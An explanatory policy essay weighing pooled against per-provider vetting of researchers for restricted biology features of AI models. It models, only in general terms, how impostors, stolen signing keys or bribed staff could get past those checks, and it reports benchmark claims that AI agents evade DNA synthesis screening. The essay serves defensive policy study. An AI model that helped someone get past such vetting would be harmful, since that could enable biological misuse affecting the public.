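# Centralized Researcher Vetting for Scientific AI: When Pooling Strengthens Security

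## What would a central vetting body take over from AI providers?

Centralized researcher vetting is a proposed way of controlling who may use AI for sensitive work in biology and chemistry. The companies and laboratories that offer scientific AI models (providers) block the riskiest kinds of help for ordinary users, and some open part of that help to scientists they have vetted. Vetting means checking who applicants are, where they work and why they need restricted access. OpenAI and Anthropic use separate vetting, in which each provider checks its own applicants. Under pooled vetting, several providers would rely on one vetting body. It would check each researcher once and issue a credential, a digital proof of the level of access the researcher may have, which every participating provider would accept.

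A central vetting body could give anyone who defeats it access to every provider at once. If well funded, it could also be much harder to defeat than many separate company checks. Which of these matters more depends a good deal on what the body holds.

### Why providers vet people as well as filter answers

Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Both examples come from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), and they show why it can be hard to tell what a request to a model is for. Someone who wants to grow a virus or purify a toxin may be working on a medicine or a weapon. The wording could be identical in both cases, and a person with bad intentions has a reason to write like a vaccine researcher.

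The usual first defense is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for restricted requests and harmful outputs. When the classifier on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is triggered, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. On August 7, 2026, it reported that these diversions had fallen by about 85% in its own testing. The gains were mostly on easier requests, such as those about lab results, symptoms and coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Even a better classifier that can tell a patient's question from a virologist's will struggle to detect someone posing as a virologist, because most of the difference lies outside the text.

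*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a set of 542 prompts for testing what AI models refuse, would apply vetting to the middle of three risk groups. That group contains 149 prompts on dual-use research, such as general methods of virus engineering, which models would answer for verified scientists. Under its proposal, models would refuse the 249 top-risk prompts, which include ways around the screening of DNA orders, to all general users, and would always answer the 144 on ordinary biology.

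OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programs roughly follow this pattern. OpenAI still blocks help with weaponization for institutions in its special access program, and Anthropic loosens some safeguards for professional research but leaves the others on. An impostor who gets through vetting therefore gains access to the middle band and, in principle, nothing above it. This limits the harm from a vetting mistake, provided the remaining filters work.

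It is less certain how much the middle band would help an attacker. Anthropic concluded from its capability assessments that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious actor. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters story from September 2026, adds that the company said it had found cases where its systems could have been used toward biological weapons, a claim that met some skepticism. However, Marshall and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which AI help gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage at virology-related lab work. The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so many participants in both groups failed to complete the workflow, and its mid-2025 models are now well behind the frontier.

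### What OpenAI and Anthropic check

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an undated application form, is for organizations that want to use the company's mainline models in the life sciences. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on the organization's behalf. The research purpose must fit the organization's mission. OpenAI can ask for more documents before approval and at any time afterwards, and the organization may use the program only for the activities in its approved application.

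The form also covers the applicant organization's internal controls, so in effect OpenAI checks the institution and relies on it to vouch for its own people. The applicant attests that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders (such as periodic access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks), and a named person who oversees use of the program. It must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours.

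Organizations that need OpenAI's most capable biology models get access separately, through GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI also has a *Life Science Research Special Access Program* for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. It reviews their biosafety and security controls and their intended use before allowing more detailed answers in dual-use areas. OpenAI does not explain how this program relates to the biology form.

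Anthropic opened its route later in 2026. On September 1, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* introduced one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1, which has stricter safeguards, is available to everyone. Life scientists can get Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, only through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program. By then, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and Mythos 5.1 was open only to a set of US organizations. In a later, undated announcement, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic invites life science researchers to apply to the program for access to the newer model.

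The government's role in Anthropic's program is the closest these announcements and terms come to vetting that extends beyond a single company. Anthropic does not say whether officials look at individual applicants. Neither company mentions accepting the other's approvals.

### Four levels of risk, and the checks at each

OpenAI and Anthropic publish what they ask for, but they say little about how much checking a given capability deserves. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organization, is the fullest public attempt to answer that question. It was written for specialized tools trained on biological data, such as protein design models, so it applies to general chat models only by analogy. It draws on interviews and a workshop with experts, and nobody has yet measured how well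 the checks keep bad actors out.

The framework combines the tool's risk with the kind of access a user has. A user can get the full model, including its code, training data and weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), or use it through an API, a connection to a model that stays on the host's computers.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
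|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene therapy virus that evade existing immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
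| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that requires the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user must pass an automated check of an email address or phone number and also show some affiliation, perhaps through an institutional address or membership in a relevant group. If the host doesn't know the institution, it can look at the institution's website.

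Users who need a reason for access must pass a stricter identity check, by video call or government identification. They must also show that they belong to the scientific community, which they can do with publications, conference participation or an ORCID record (a permanent online identifier for researchers). If there is a training module on preventing misuse, the host confirms that they have completed it. For a specific project, the host also examines grant papers or evidence that the institution supports or oversees the work, and may contact a colleague who knows the plans.

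API access requires somewhat lighter checks than downloading the weights because the host can monitor how people use the model and cut them off. No one can recall weights that have been downloaded. A vetting body's power to revoke credentials is therefore far more useful when the model stays on the provider's machines.

OpenAI is fairly strict by this standard. Because it hosts its models, the standard would require users only to give a reason for using them, even for a high-risk model. OpenAI goes beyond this by limiting each organization to the activities in its application, which is close to a project check. Companies that sell synthetic DNA go further. Carter and Butchello note that these companies often request signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer for the riskiest orders.

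All of these checks require judgment, so two honest reviewers could read the same file and disagree. Carter and Butchello say that the outcome depends on the good-faith judgment of whoever decides, and they warn that common signs of legitimacy favor established, well-resourced institutions over newer ones and those in the Global South.

### One virologist, three providers

In a hypothetical case, a virologist at a small veterinary institute applies to three AI providers for help with a vaccine for a livestock disease.

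The first is a large company with a form like OpenAI's. Her institute has to be the applicant, so she spends two weeks finding someone authorized to sign. She sends a passport scan, a list of publications and her grant letter. The second, also a large company, holds a video call, asks for the grant letter again and approves the institute, whose administrator then switches on access for her group. The third is a small firm with one protein design tool and no dedicated vetting staff. An engineer sees her institutional email address and gives her access the same afternoon.

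Her three approvals now rest on three different standards. Two companies hold copies of her grant letter. Each of the three companies can see records of only part of her work. If the second company catches somebody misusing her account, the other two may never hear about it. When she changes jobs, she loses her old access only at the companies that someone remembers to tell.

If she applies to one vetting body instead, a reviewer there checks her passport, calls the institute, reads the grant letter and approves her for a stated level of access. The body creates a credential and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the body holds. Each provider uses the matching public key to confirm that the credential came from the body and that nobody has altered it. No provider needs to see her passport. The providers still run their own classifiers and can turn her away. When she leaves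 the institute, the body revokes the credential, and all three providers stop honoring it if their systems check for revocations often enough.

The same convenience would also help an impostor who had stolen the researcher's passport. Without the vetting body, he would have to deceive each company separately to get into all of them, although he would quickly get past the engineer at the small firm. If he deceives the vetting body's one reviewer, all three providers let him in.

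### The four things providers could pool

In the virologist's story, the central body took over several separate jobs. Providers could hand over some of them and keep the rest, although the term "centralized vetting" tends to suggest an all-or-nothing choice.

One task a central vetting body would take over is deciding whether a person may have a given level of access. It could make these decisions for everyone yet return applicants' documents and keep only each outcome and its expiry date.

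The registry is the body's store of records on applicants and credential holders. A full registry helps the body handle appeals and renewals, and spot applicants who come back under another name. It also collects identity documents and project plans from many people who work with dangerous agents. The body can choose how much of this to keep, and strict deletion rules would make it a less valuable target.

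Issuing power is the ability to create credentials that providers will accept, and it includes control of the signing keys. Deciding whom to approve and issuing credentials are separate steps even inside one company. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes how the company first approves an organization and then issues a "grant", which the organization assigns to a group of its people. If a central body makes the decisions and providers automatically open access whenever it sends a "yes", anyone who can forge a "yes" has issuing power, even if issuing is officially left to the providers. To keep the two powers separate, someone else must be able to stop a false approval, such as a provider that makes a brief check of its own or a separate office that must countersign.

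Activity logs, which record what approved researchers ask the models to do, are the hardest to pool. For some customers, even the provider will soon stop holding them directly. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for its Mythos models by default, but under its planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the prompts and answers will sit in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated monitoring will still run on them, but by default the customer will do any human review. A vetting body that wanted to read logs from every provider would be asking Anthropic for data that it designed a system to avoid collecting. A request for only alerts, or only the fact that a provider has suspended someone, would be much smaller.

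### Three ways a vetting body can fail

Wrongful admission means granting access to someone who intends harm. The reviewer may have missed a forged letter, or the applicant may be a real scientist with a clean record who plans to misuse the access. Identity checks can't catch the second case because every document is genuine. The harm is done through one credential, which the body can revoke once somebody notices. Separate vetting can also admit the wrong person, but under pooling a single mistake can give that person access to every participating provider.

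Theft of records means that an attacker copies the registry, or the logs if the body holds them. The theft doesn't by itself give the attacker access to any model, but it reveals who has access to sensitive capabilities and exposes the documents they used to prove their identity. The attacker can use this information for blackmail or impersonation, so theft of records can later lead to wrongful admission. Theft is also the failure that the body can do least to repair, because a researcher can't change her past projects the way she can change a password.

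The worst case is that an attacker gains the power to issue credentials, either by copying the signing key or by bribing an employee who can use it. The attacker can then create any number of credentials for people who don't exist without having to fool a reviewer, and each will pass the providers' tests because its signature is valid. Revoking one credential achieves little, so the body has to withdraw the key, work out which credentials are real and reissue those. Every honest researcher may lose access in the meantime.

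### The objection and the case against it

Critics of pooling object that a central body is a single point of failure, a component whose failure defeats the whole system. A thief who stole its keys would get into every company, not just one as with separate vetting, and that larger prize should attract more capable attackers, including states. A reviewer's mistake would also affect every provider.

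The objection is strongest against pooling the power to issue credentials. It is weaker against a shared decision that each provider can still overrule, and weakest against a registry that holds almost nothing. It also rests on the assumption that the separate companies are already reasonably well protected.

The case for pooling rests on three claims, one of which is that it strengthens security. A body that serves many providers could pay for specialist staff, round-the-clock monitoring and dedicated hardware for its keys, which a small firm with one protein tool is unlikely to buy for itself. This claim concerns the registry and the issuing power, where a successful theft would do the most harm. However, being able to afford these protections doesn't guarantee that the body would spend its budget well.

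A central body could also apply consistent standards when deciding who gets access. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards across the field, lists inconsistent customer verification among cloud and computing providers as a current gap. Carter and Butchello expect that shared platforms for managed access would make the checks clearer and more consistent, partly because some developers would struggle to maintain them alone. This is better evidence that standards are inconsistent than that a central body is the solution. Providers could also become more consistent by adopting common written rules while still vetting separately, and if a central body had a bad rule, it would apply that rule to everyone.

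The last claimed benefit is better detection, because a person who spreads suspicious requests across three providers may look ordinary to each of them. Anomaly detection means finding applications or activity that depart from the expected pattern and deserve investigation. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes using it across institutions for one of its tiers of hazardous biological data, which researchers would use inside controlled computing environments. The proposal is designed to guard data, and no results yet show how much misuse it would catch. The benefit also depends on what providers agree to share. A body that sees only applications could notice the same forged letter under two names, but it would need providers' logs, or at least alerts drawn from them, to notice one project split among three models.

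## When does the weakest provider set the protection for all?

An impostor who wants help with a restricted virology task needs approval from only one provider with a good enough model. In the virologist's story, the small firm's approval was the easiest to get, and it would have been no harder to get if the two large companies had doubled the length of their forms. This is weakest-link protection, in which an attacker needs to defeat only the least protected member of a group. Much of the case for pooled vetting depends on it, but AI providers only partly meet its conditions.

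### Three ways that efforts combine

When one company stops someone from using AI to build a biological weapon, every provider benefits. Economists call a benefit shared this way a public good. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that how much of a public good a group gets depends on how its members' efforts combine. Under summation, the efforts add up. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest effort counts, and under the best-shot rule, only the largest.

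*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) applies these rules to computer systems that several people maintain, and explains them with city walls. A wall's strength may depend on the builders' combined work. If the wall's height is uneven, the city's safety depends on the lowest stretch. If the city has several walls, only the highest one may matter.

The weakest provider comes closest to setting the protection for all when the risk is wrongful admission, as long as any one provider's model would serve the attacker's purpose. Extra care at a strict company doesn't make up for an engineer at another firm who approves everybody.

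Varian was mainly interested in free riding, or leaving the work to others. In his model, each party chooses how much effort, x, to make. Effort costs it c per unit, and it gains v if the system holds. It tries to maximize P(F) × v − c × x, where F is the group's combined effort (the sum, the minimum or the maximum) and P(F) is the chance that the system holds. When F is the sum, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort and the rest make none. The result is the same when F is the maximum, which is called the best-shot rule.

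Under the weakest-link rule, one party's effort can't replace another's, so nobody can free ride in that way. But nobody gains by exceeding the lowest effort either. The careful parties drop to the level of whichever party has the lowest ratio of benefit to cost, and that party settles how reliable the whole system is. (Everyone could also settle on some even lower effort. Varian treats the highest of these outcomes as the likely one.)

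A made-up example shows how large the loss can be. Ten parties each gain 1 if the system holds. Each unit of effort costs nine of them 0.02 and the tenth 0.5. Suppose the chance of failure falls exponentially as the weakest party's effort, x, rises, so that the system holds with probability P = 1 − e⁻ˣ. Each party then wants to stop where the chance of failure equals its own cost per unit of effort. The tenth party stops at 50%, and the other nine gain nothing by going further. The group as a whole would do best with a failure rate of 6.8%, which equals the average cost.

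In Varian's model, this shortfall comes entirely from differences between the parties. Identical parties choose the right amount of effort, however many there are. When the cost of effort varies, adding parties makes the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include one with very high costs. AI providers clearly vary in this way. A company with a security department can add a video call to its vetting process far more easily than a firm with one protein tool and no vetting staff.

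The prediction that careful parties will lower their protection to match the weakest is less convincing for AI. A company has its own reasons not to be the one whose model helped a terrorist, even if the terrorist could have gone elsewhere, and OpenAI and Anthropic do ask for more than an email address. Hirshleifer was also fairly optimistic, concluding that groups fall short of the ideal least under the weakest-link rule, more under summation, and most under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, reported that people in their experiments behaved much as this theory predicts.

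However, this optimism assumes that the weakest provider cares about the result. A small firm that can't imagine its tool contributing to an attack sees almost no benefit in vetting, and an attacker can use that firm's model whatever the other nine do.

Varian's remedy is a legal standard of due care. If the system fails, any party that fell below the standard pays the others for their losses. This would raise the lowest effort while leaving each company to do its own vetting, so the weakest-link problem doesn't by itself prove that a central body is necessary. Liability is unlikely to motivate a small firm much, though, since the firm could never cover the damage from an epidemic.

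### The chance of getting in somewhere

In Varian's weakest-link model, protection depends only on the lowest effort any participant makes. Vetting also involves luck, and an impostor rejected by one provider can try the next, so errors by stronger providers matter too.

Suppose that each provider wrongly admits a share p of malicious applicants, and that the providers' errors are independent. All n providers reject a given malicious applicant with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the applicant's chance of getting in somewhere is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For ten providers that each wrongly admit 5%, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A single vetting body that judged people no better than any of the ten would admit the applicant 5% of the time.

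Most of that gain depends on the providers' errors being independent. Suppose instead that 5% of malicious applicants are real scientists with clean records, whom all ten providers would approve, and that all ten would reject the other 95%. Each provider still wrongly admits 5%, but anyone rejected by one would be rejected by the rest. The chance of getting in somewhere is therefore also 5%, and pooling doesn't lower it. Actual providers' errors are probably partly independent. Providers check many of the same things, such as publications and institutional addresses, but a tired reviewer's mistake at one company doesn't make a mistake at another more likely.

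Suppose one lax provider admits half of malicious applicants and the other nine admit 2% each. If their errors are independent, a malicious applicant who tries all ten has a 1 − 0.5 × 0.98⁹, or about 58%, chance of getting in somewhere. If the nine strict providers halve their error rate to 1%, that chance falls only to 54%. If the lax provider improves to 2% instead, it falls to 18%.

The attacker's chance of success also depends on whether he knows which provider is lax. If he can make only one application, he succeeds 50% of the time when he knows and 6.8% of the time when he picks a provider at random.

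### When one admission isn't enough

These calculations assume that the attacker needs only one approval. That is true when the models are substitutes, meaning that any of them would give him roughly the help he wants.

The leading general-purpose models may be fairly close substitutes. Marshall and colleagues collected the developers' own risk ratings for several recent models. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as having high capability in biology and chemistry. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 didn't reach its threshold for helping experts create novel biological weapons, but took precautions against the model helping people with basic technical training produce known ones. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below its critical level but above its early-warning threshold. Each company uses its own scale, so the ratings don't show which model would help an attacker most, but they suggest that several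 companies have models near the levels that worry them.

One general model can also cover several stages of a project. *ABC-Bench* tests AI agents (systems that carry out multistep tasks with software tools) on biological work. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, every agent tested beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments, evading synthesis screening and programming laboratory robots. The same review reports a 2026 study in which novices with AI help were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. It also finds that hands-on laboratory skill remains a substantial barrier, and approval from more AI providers would not remove it.

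Specialized tools are different because they can't always replace one another. A program that designs proteins can't replace one that predicts how a virus will mutate, and an attacker with access to both may be able to do more than with either alone. In the simplest case, each extra model adds the same amount of harm. If ten models are vetted separately, each with an independent 5% risk of letting the attacker in, he gets access to 0.5 models on average. If one pooled system vets users for all ten and has a 5% risk of letting him in, he also gets 0.5 models on average, so the expected harm is equal. However, separate vetting often lets him into at least one model, usually only one, while pooled vetting rarely lets him in but gives him all ten when it does.

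If an attacker needs several models at once, separate vetting can be safer than centralized vetting. The table shows the chance that an attacker gets what he needs when each check wrongly admits 5% of malicious applicants.

| What the attacker needs | Ten separate providers, independent errors | One vetting body |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the ten models | 40% | 5% |
| Any two | 8.6% | 5% |
| Any three | 1.2% | 5% |
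| Two particular models | 0.25% | 5% |

In the bottom row, the attacker has to pass two specific checks, so one good check is enough to stop him. Under this best-shot rule, pooling approval removes a useful second check. The weakest-link argument is therefore strongest for general models that compete with one another and much weaker for specialized tools that do different jobs.

### Do people seek out the laxest gate?

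In the calculation, the attacker who knew where to apply did far better than the one who chose at random. Some of the clearest evidence on whether real people seek out weak rules comes from American gun laws, which vary from state to state.

Knight's *State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities* (2013) used federal records that trace guns recovered by police to the state where a dealer first sold them. The data covered 145,321 guns traced in 2009, according to The Journalist's Resource's *How state policy affects how guns move between states*. About a third were first sold in another state. For each pair of states, Knight compared the number of guns recovered in one state that came from the other with the number bought in-state, and tested whether differences in the two states' gun laws helped explain the flow.

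Guns tended to move from states with weak laws to states with strict ones, and more moved between nearby states. Illinois had fairly strict laws, while Indiana, Kentucky, Missouri and Wisconsin had weak ones. Brown University (2011), announcing an earlier version of the study, gave the example of guns from Indiana recovered in Illinois. Criminals were also more likely to have guns in states near others with weak laws. This last result matters most for the comparison because it suggests that weak laws in one state partly undo the protection that strict laws provide in a nearby state.

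The traces show where a dealer sold a gun, but not why it moved. Some guns cross a state line because their owners move house. About two-thirds of the guns came from the state where police found them, so many people didn't look for a state with weaker laws, or didn't need to because their own state's laws were weak.

The laxest provider could well attract applicants more strongly in AI than in gun sales, because applying to an AI company in another country takes no longer than applying to one nearby, while guns bought in Indiana have to be driven to Chicago. But an AI company can refuse all foreign applicants, as Anthropic did in practice when it opened Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organizations.

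### Uneven checks among DNA suppliers

Companies that make DNA to order face the closest version of this problem in biology. They can screen orders by checking what was ordered and who ordered it. IFP, a US think tank that wants governments to make screening mandatory, counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that can make gene-length DNA in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Some have screened voluntarily for more than a decade through an industry consortium, while others screen poorly or not at all. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Experts argued heatedly over its method, but IFP says that several unpublished studies support its general conclusion.

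The reasons resemble those in Varian's model. Screening mostly benefits other people, and nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, so a supplier sees little benefit to itself. Screening also has a small cost. Software can check a sequence cheaply, and some of it is free. Checking a customer is harder because someone has to go through publications, affiliations and sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. As long as screening is voluntary, a supplier that pays for these checks competes with suppliers that don't.

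IFP nonetheless argues that the weakest-link view is wrong for DNA. An attacker who can't tell which suppliers screen must consider that an order may trigger an investigation. Some attackers will give up before ordering, and order records may help catch others. IFP and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande modeled an attacker who may be deterred, find a supplier that doesn't screen, be caught, or try again. In the model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% barely improved protection. Protection improved rapidly once the share passed 50–60%, and IFP recommends a target of 80%.

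This is a good objection to the simplest form of the weakest-link argument, which ignores the consequences of a failed attempt for the attacker. But it comes from a model built on assumptions about how attackers behave, and IFP's main illustration, LoJack, doesn't fit that model very well. LoJack is a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars, and car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one. In IFP's own model, such patchy coverage would give almost no protection for DNA orders. This is probably because a car thief steals again and again, so even a small risk per car adds up, while someone assembling a weapon may need only a few successful orders.

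IFP's argument also depends on attackers not knowing which suppliers screen. IFP warns against publishing a list of those suppliers because it would show attackers which companies to avoid. Pooled vetting for AI would more or less require such a list, since researchers have to know which providers accept the credential, and attackers could use the list to choose other providers.

It is already easy to find out how cautious a model is with ordinary users. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports results for 52 open and closed models from ten developers. On prompts that models should refuse to answer for the general public, refusal rates varied by more than 90 percentage points. The benchmark measures refusals, not vetting, but a provider whose model answers almost everything has little reason to vet anyone.

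### Providers that stay out

A vetting body can raise the standard only at providers that accept its decisions. If the nine strict providers in the earlier example pool their vetting and the body admits 2% of malicious applicants, the attacker's chance of getting in somewhere falls from 58% to 51%. If the lax provider also joins and the body's error rate stays the same, the chance falls to 2%, so most of the benefit comes from including the lax provider.

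Unfortunately, the tenth member is also the least likely to join. A company that hardly vets anyone now would take on a new cost by joining, and if it stayed out, it might win customers from the pool by offering quicker access. A central body could make joining more attractive by vetting researchers cheaply or for free, particularly for small firms that would otherwise need to hire someone.

Customers can also apply pressure. IFP spoke to a German DNA supplier that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants, which required them to buy from a supplier that screens. A similar grant condition could lead AI providers to join a vetting body if enough of their customers rely on such grants.

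If some providers don't adopt researcher vetting voluntarily, governments would have to require it. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, describes the first serious bipartisan US legislation to make DNA screening mandatory, which follows two decades of voluntary efforts. An equivalent law for AI would still leave out providers in countries that didn't adopt one.

### Models that anyone can download

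Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so in the calculation it counts as a provider that admits everyone. Its p is 100%, so the attacker's chance of getting in somewhere is also 100%, however strict the other providers are.

Vetting only restricts access to what the best restricted model can do beyond the best open model for the same task. Open models aren't necessarily as capable as restricted ones, so vetting can still be useful. But where an open model is at least as capable, neither separate nor pooled vetting adds protection.

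For specialized biological tools, the difference may already be small. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of those the survey classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. That is a small number of tools, since only 57 were examined. But the survey found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, so developers don't seem to have held back the riskiest ones.

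Open general-purpose models have tended to trail the best closed ones, so vetting has more to protect, at least for a time. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows how developers decide whether another release is safe. Meta tested its open coding model on biology and chemistry, including virology questions and experimental design. The model did no better than three similar open models, Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick, so Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of a catastrophe. This approach is reasonable for a single release, but it takes as given the level of capability that earlier open models have reached. That level can only rise, because nobody can recall an open model after its release, as the University of Oxford (2025) notes in announcing a study of safeguards.

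The Oxford study, with the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to solve this by filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data. Its co-author Stephen Casper said that the resulting model had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts. Results were less reassuring for Evo 2, a biological model that works with genome sequences. Its developers left viruses known to infect humans out of the training data, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that other researchers later restored some of the missing ability through extra training. They achieved only modest performance, so filtering still made misuse harder but didn't rule it out.

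*ABC-Bench* (2026) suggests applying an earlier proposal to highly dual-use agent capabilities. Developers would keep these capabilities out of the next generation of widely available models, especially open ones, while accredited researchers could still access them after identity checks. If developers did this, vetting would control access to more capabilities. But a vetting body couldn't make them do it, and a single developer that released a comparable open model would undo the restriction for everyone.

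## Does one well-funded body achieve stronger security than many small ones?

An attacker can get access without fooling a reviewer by breaking into the computers that hold the registry and the signing keys. Supporters of pooling argue that a body with the combined security budgets of ten companies would be much harder to break into than any one of them. The economic reasoning is fairly strong, but the evidence from real organizations is more mixed. Some of it suggests that the risk is highest early on, while everyone is still moving to the new arrangement.

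### Costs that barely grow with the number of researchers

An organization needs an analyst on duty at all times to notice break-ins promptly. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee covers about 40, so this takes 4.2 people, before holidays and sick leave. A firm with fifty approved researchers needs this coverage as much as a body with fifty thousand does, though the larger body will need somewhat more staff because it will have more alerts to investigate. Ten providers that each keep their own watch need 42 people in total, while one body could probably do the same job with five or ten.

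Protecting the signing keys also costs nearly the same whether they sign a hundred credentials or a hundred thousand. The usual precaution is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs credentials without the key ever leaving it. An organization that uses one also needs a backup device at another site, a rule that no employee can operate it alone, and someone with the expertise to set this up. Independent testing, in which outside specialists try to break in and report how they did it, costs more for a complicated system, but the number of names in the registry hardly affects the price.

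Reviewing applicants is different because each file takes a reviewer's time. A DNA supplier that checks ten times as many customers by hand, for example, presumably pays about ten times as much. Pooling saves money here only when several providers would otherwise run the same check on the same researcher.

Larger organizations take more precautions. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) covered 2,112 businesses and found that 76% of large businesses had a formal incident response plan, compared with 57% of medium-sized businesses and 21% of micro businesses, the smallest class. It also found that 48% of large businesses reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, compared with 12% of micro businesses. A response plan is close to a pure fixed cost, because it covers the whole company once someone has spent a few days writing it,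 yet most micro businesses don't have one.

### What ten times the money buys

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, set out a model of how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. One of the formulas they used for the chance of a breach is:

S = v / (αz + 1)^β

S is the probability that an attack succeeds if one occurs. The vulnerability, v, is that probability if the firm spends nothing extra on security, and z is the extra spending. The parameters α and β describe how productive the spending is, and the larger they are, the faster S falls as z rises; α must be greater than 0 and β at least 1. Under this formula, more spending always lowers the risk, but each unit lowers it less than the one before, and no finite amount brings it to zero.

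Suppose v is 0.5, α and β are both 1, and ten providers have one unit of money each. An attack on any one provider succeeds with probability 0.5 / (1 + 1), or 25%. If somebody attacks all ten and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. If the ten give their money to one vetting body, an attack on it succeeds with probability 0.5 / (10 + 1), or about 4.5%.

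The 94% figure makes separate vetting look slightly worse than it is, because a breach at one provider exposes only that provider's applicants, while a breach at the central body exposes everyone. The risk to each researcher is a more useful comparison. A researcher who has given documents to a single provider has a 25% chance of having them exposed. For one who has registered with three providers, like the virologist with her grant letter, the chance is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. Pooling reduces the chance to 4.5% for both researchers.

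These parameter values are assumed, and nobody has estimated v, α or β for an AI provider or a vetting body. The example's conclusion also follows from its setup. In any formula where spending lowers risk, one registry guarded by ten units of spending is safer than each of ten registries guarded by one unit, so the choice of formula affects only the size of the gap.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the formula. Gordon and Loeb also used a second one, S = v^(αz+1), which meets all the same assumptions. With the same v and α, one unit of money again gives a 25% chance of a breach, so nobody could tell from the ten separate providers which formula applies. But for the pooled body, the second formula gives a 0.05% chance, about ninety times lower than the first.

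Some risk may also remain no matter how much a body spends. For example, a bribed employee who is allowed to use the signing device doesn't have to defeat it. Gordon and Loeb allow for this in a footnote by separating out the part of the vulnerability that spending can't reduce. If that part is 10 of the original 50 percentage points, the separate providers' risk rises from 25% to 30%, and the pooled body's from 4.5% to 13.6%. The pooled body is still safer, but its advantage shrinks from more than fivefold to about twofold. As a body's technical defenses improve, a larger share of its remaining risk comes from its own people.

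### Would the body spend all ten units?

In the model, a firm keeps spending until the next unit of money would save only one unit of expected loss. With α and β at 1, the best amount to spend is z* = √(vL) − 1, where L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability of an attack. A provider that chooses to spend one unit therefore has an L of 8 units.

A body holding everything that the ten providers held would have an L of 80. Its best amount is √40 − 1, or about 5.3 units, which is little more than half of what the ten were spending between them. Its breach probability would be 7.9%. So a body that behaved like an ordinary firm would be both cheaper and safer than the ten separate providers, but it wouldn't reach the 4.5% that supporters might have expected from adding up the budgets. (Whether members would keep paying even 5.3 units is a separate worry.)

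The body has good reason to spend more than this. Gordon and Loeb model a firm that counts only its own losses, and they say the model isn't meant for protecting public assets or for losses that could be catastrophic. Stolen issuing power could cause catastrophic losses, mostly to people who are neither members nor customers of the body.

The model also leaves out the fixed costs of setting up security, which supporters of pooling care about most. Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm already has some security staff and equipment, so any extra spending helps at once. This is reasonable for a large company but much less so for the small firm with one protein tool. Suppose that an organization must spend its first 0.8 units on basics before any further spending helps. Each small provider then has only 0.2 units left, and its breach probability is 42%. The body has 9.2 units left, and its breach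 probability barely changes, to 4.9%.

Gordon and Loeb point out that a firm won't invest in security at all if the fixed cost is large enough. In the example, security spending costs a provider 1 unit and cuts its expected loss by 2, for a net gain of 1 unit. If the provider first had to pay a fixed cost of more than 1 unit, it would do better to spend nothing, and its breach probability would stay at 50%. The body would still find security worthwhile with a fixed cost of 28 units. This may be the most realistic version of the argument for pooling, because small firms that don't hire a night watch are acting sensibly from their own point of view.

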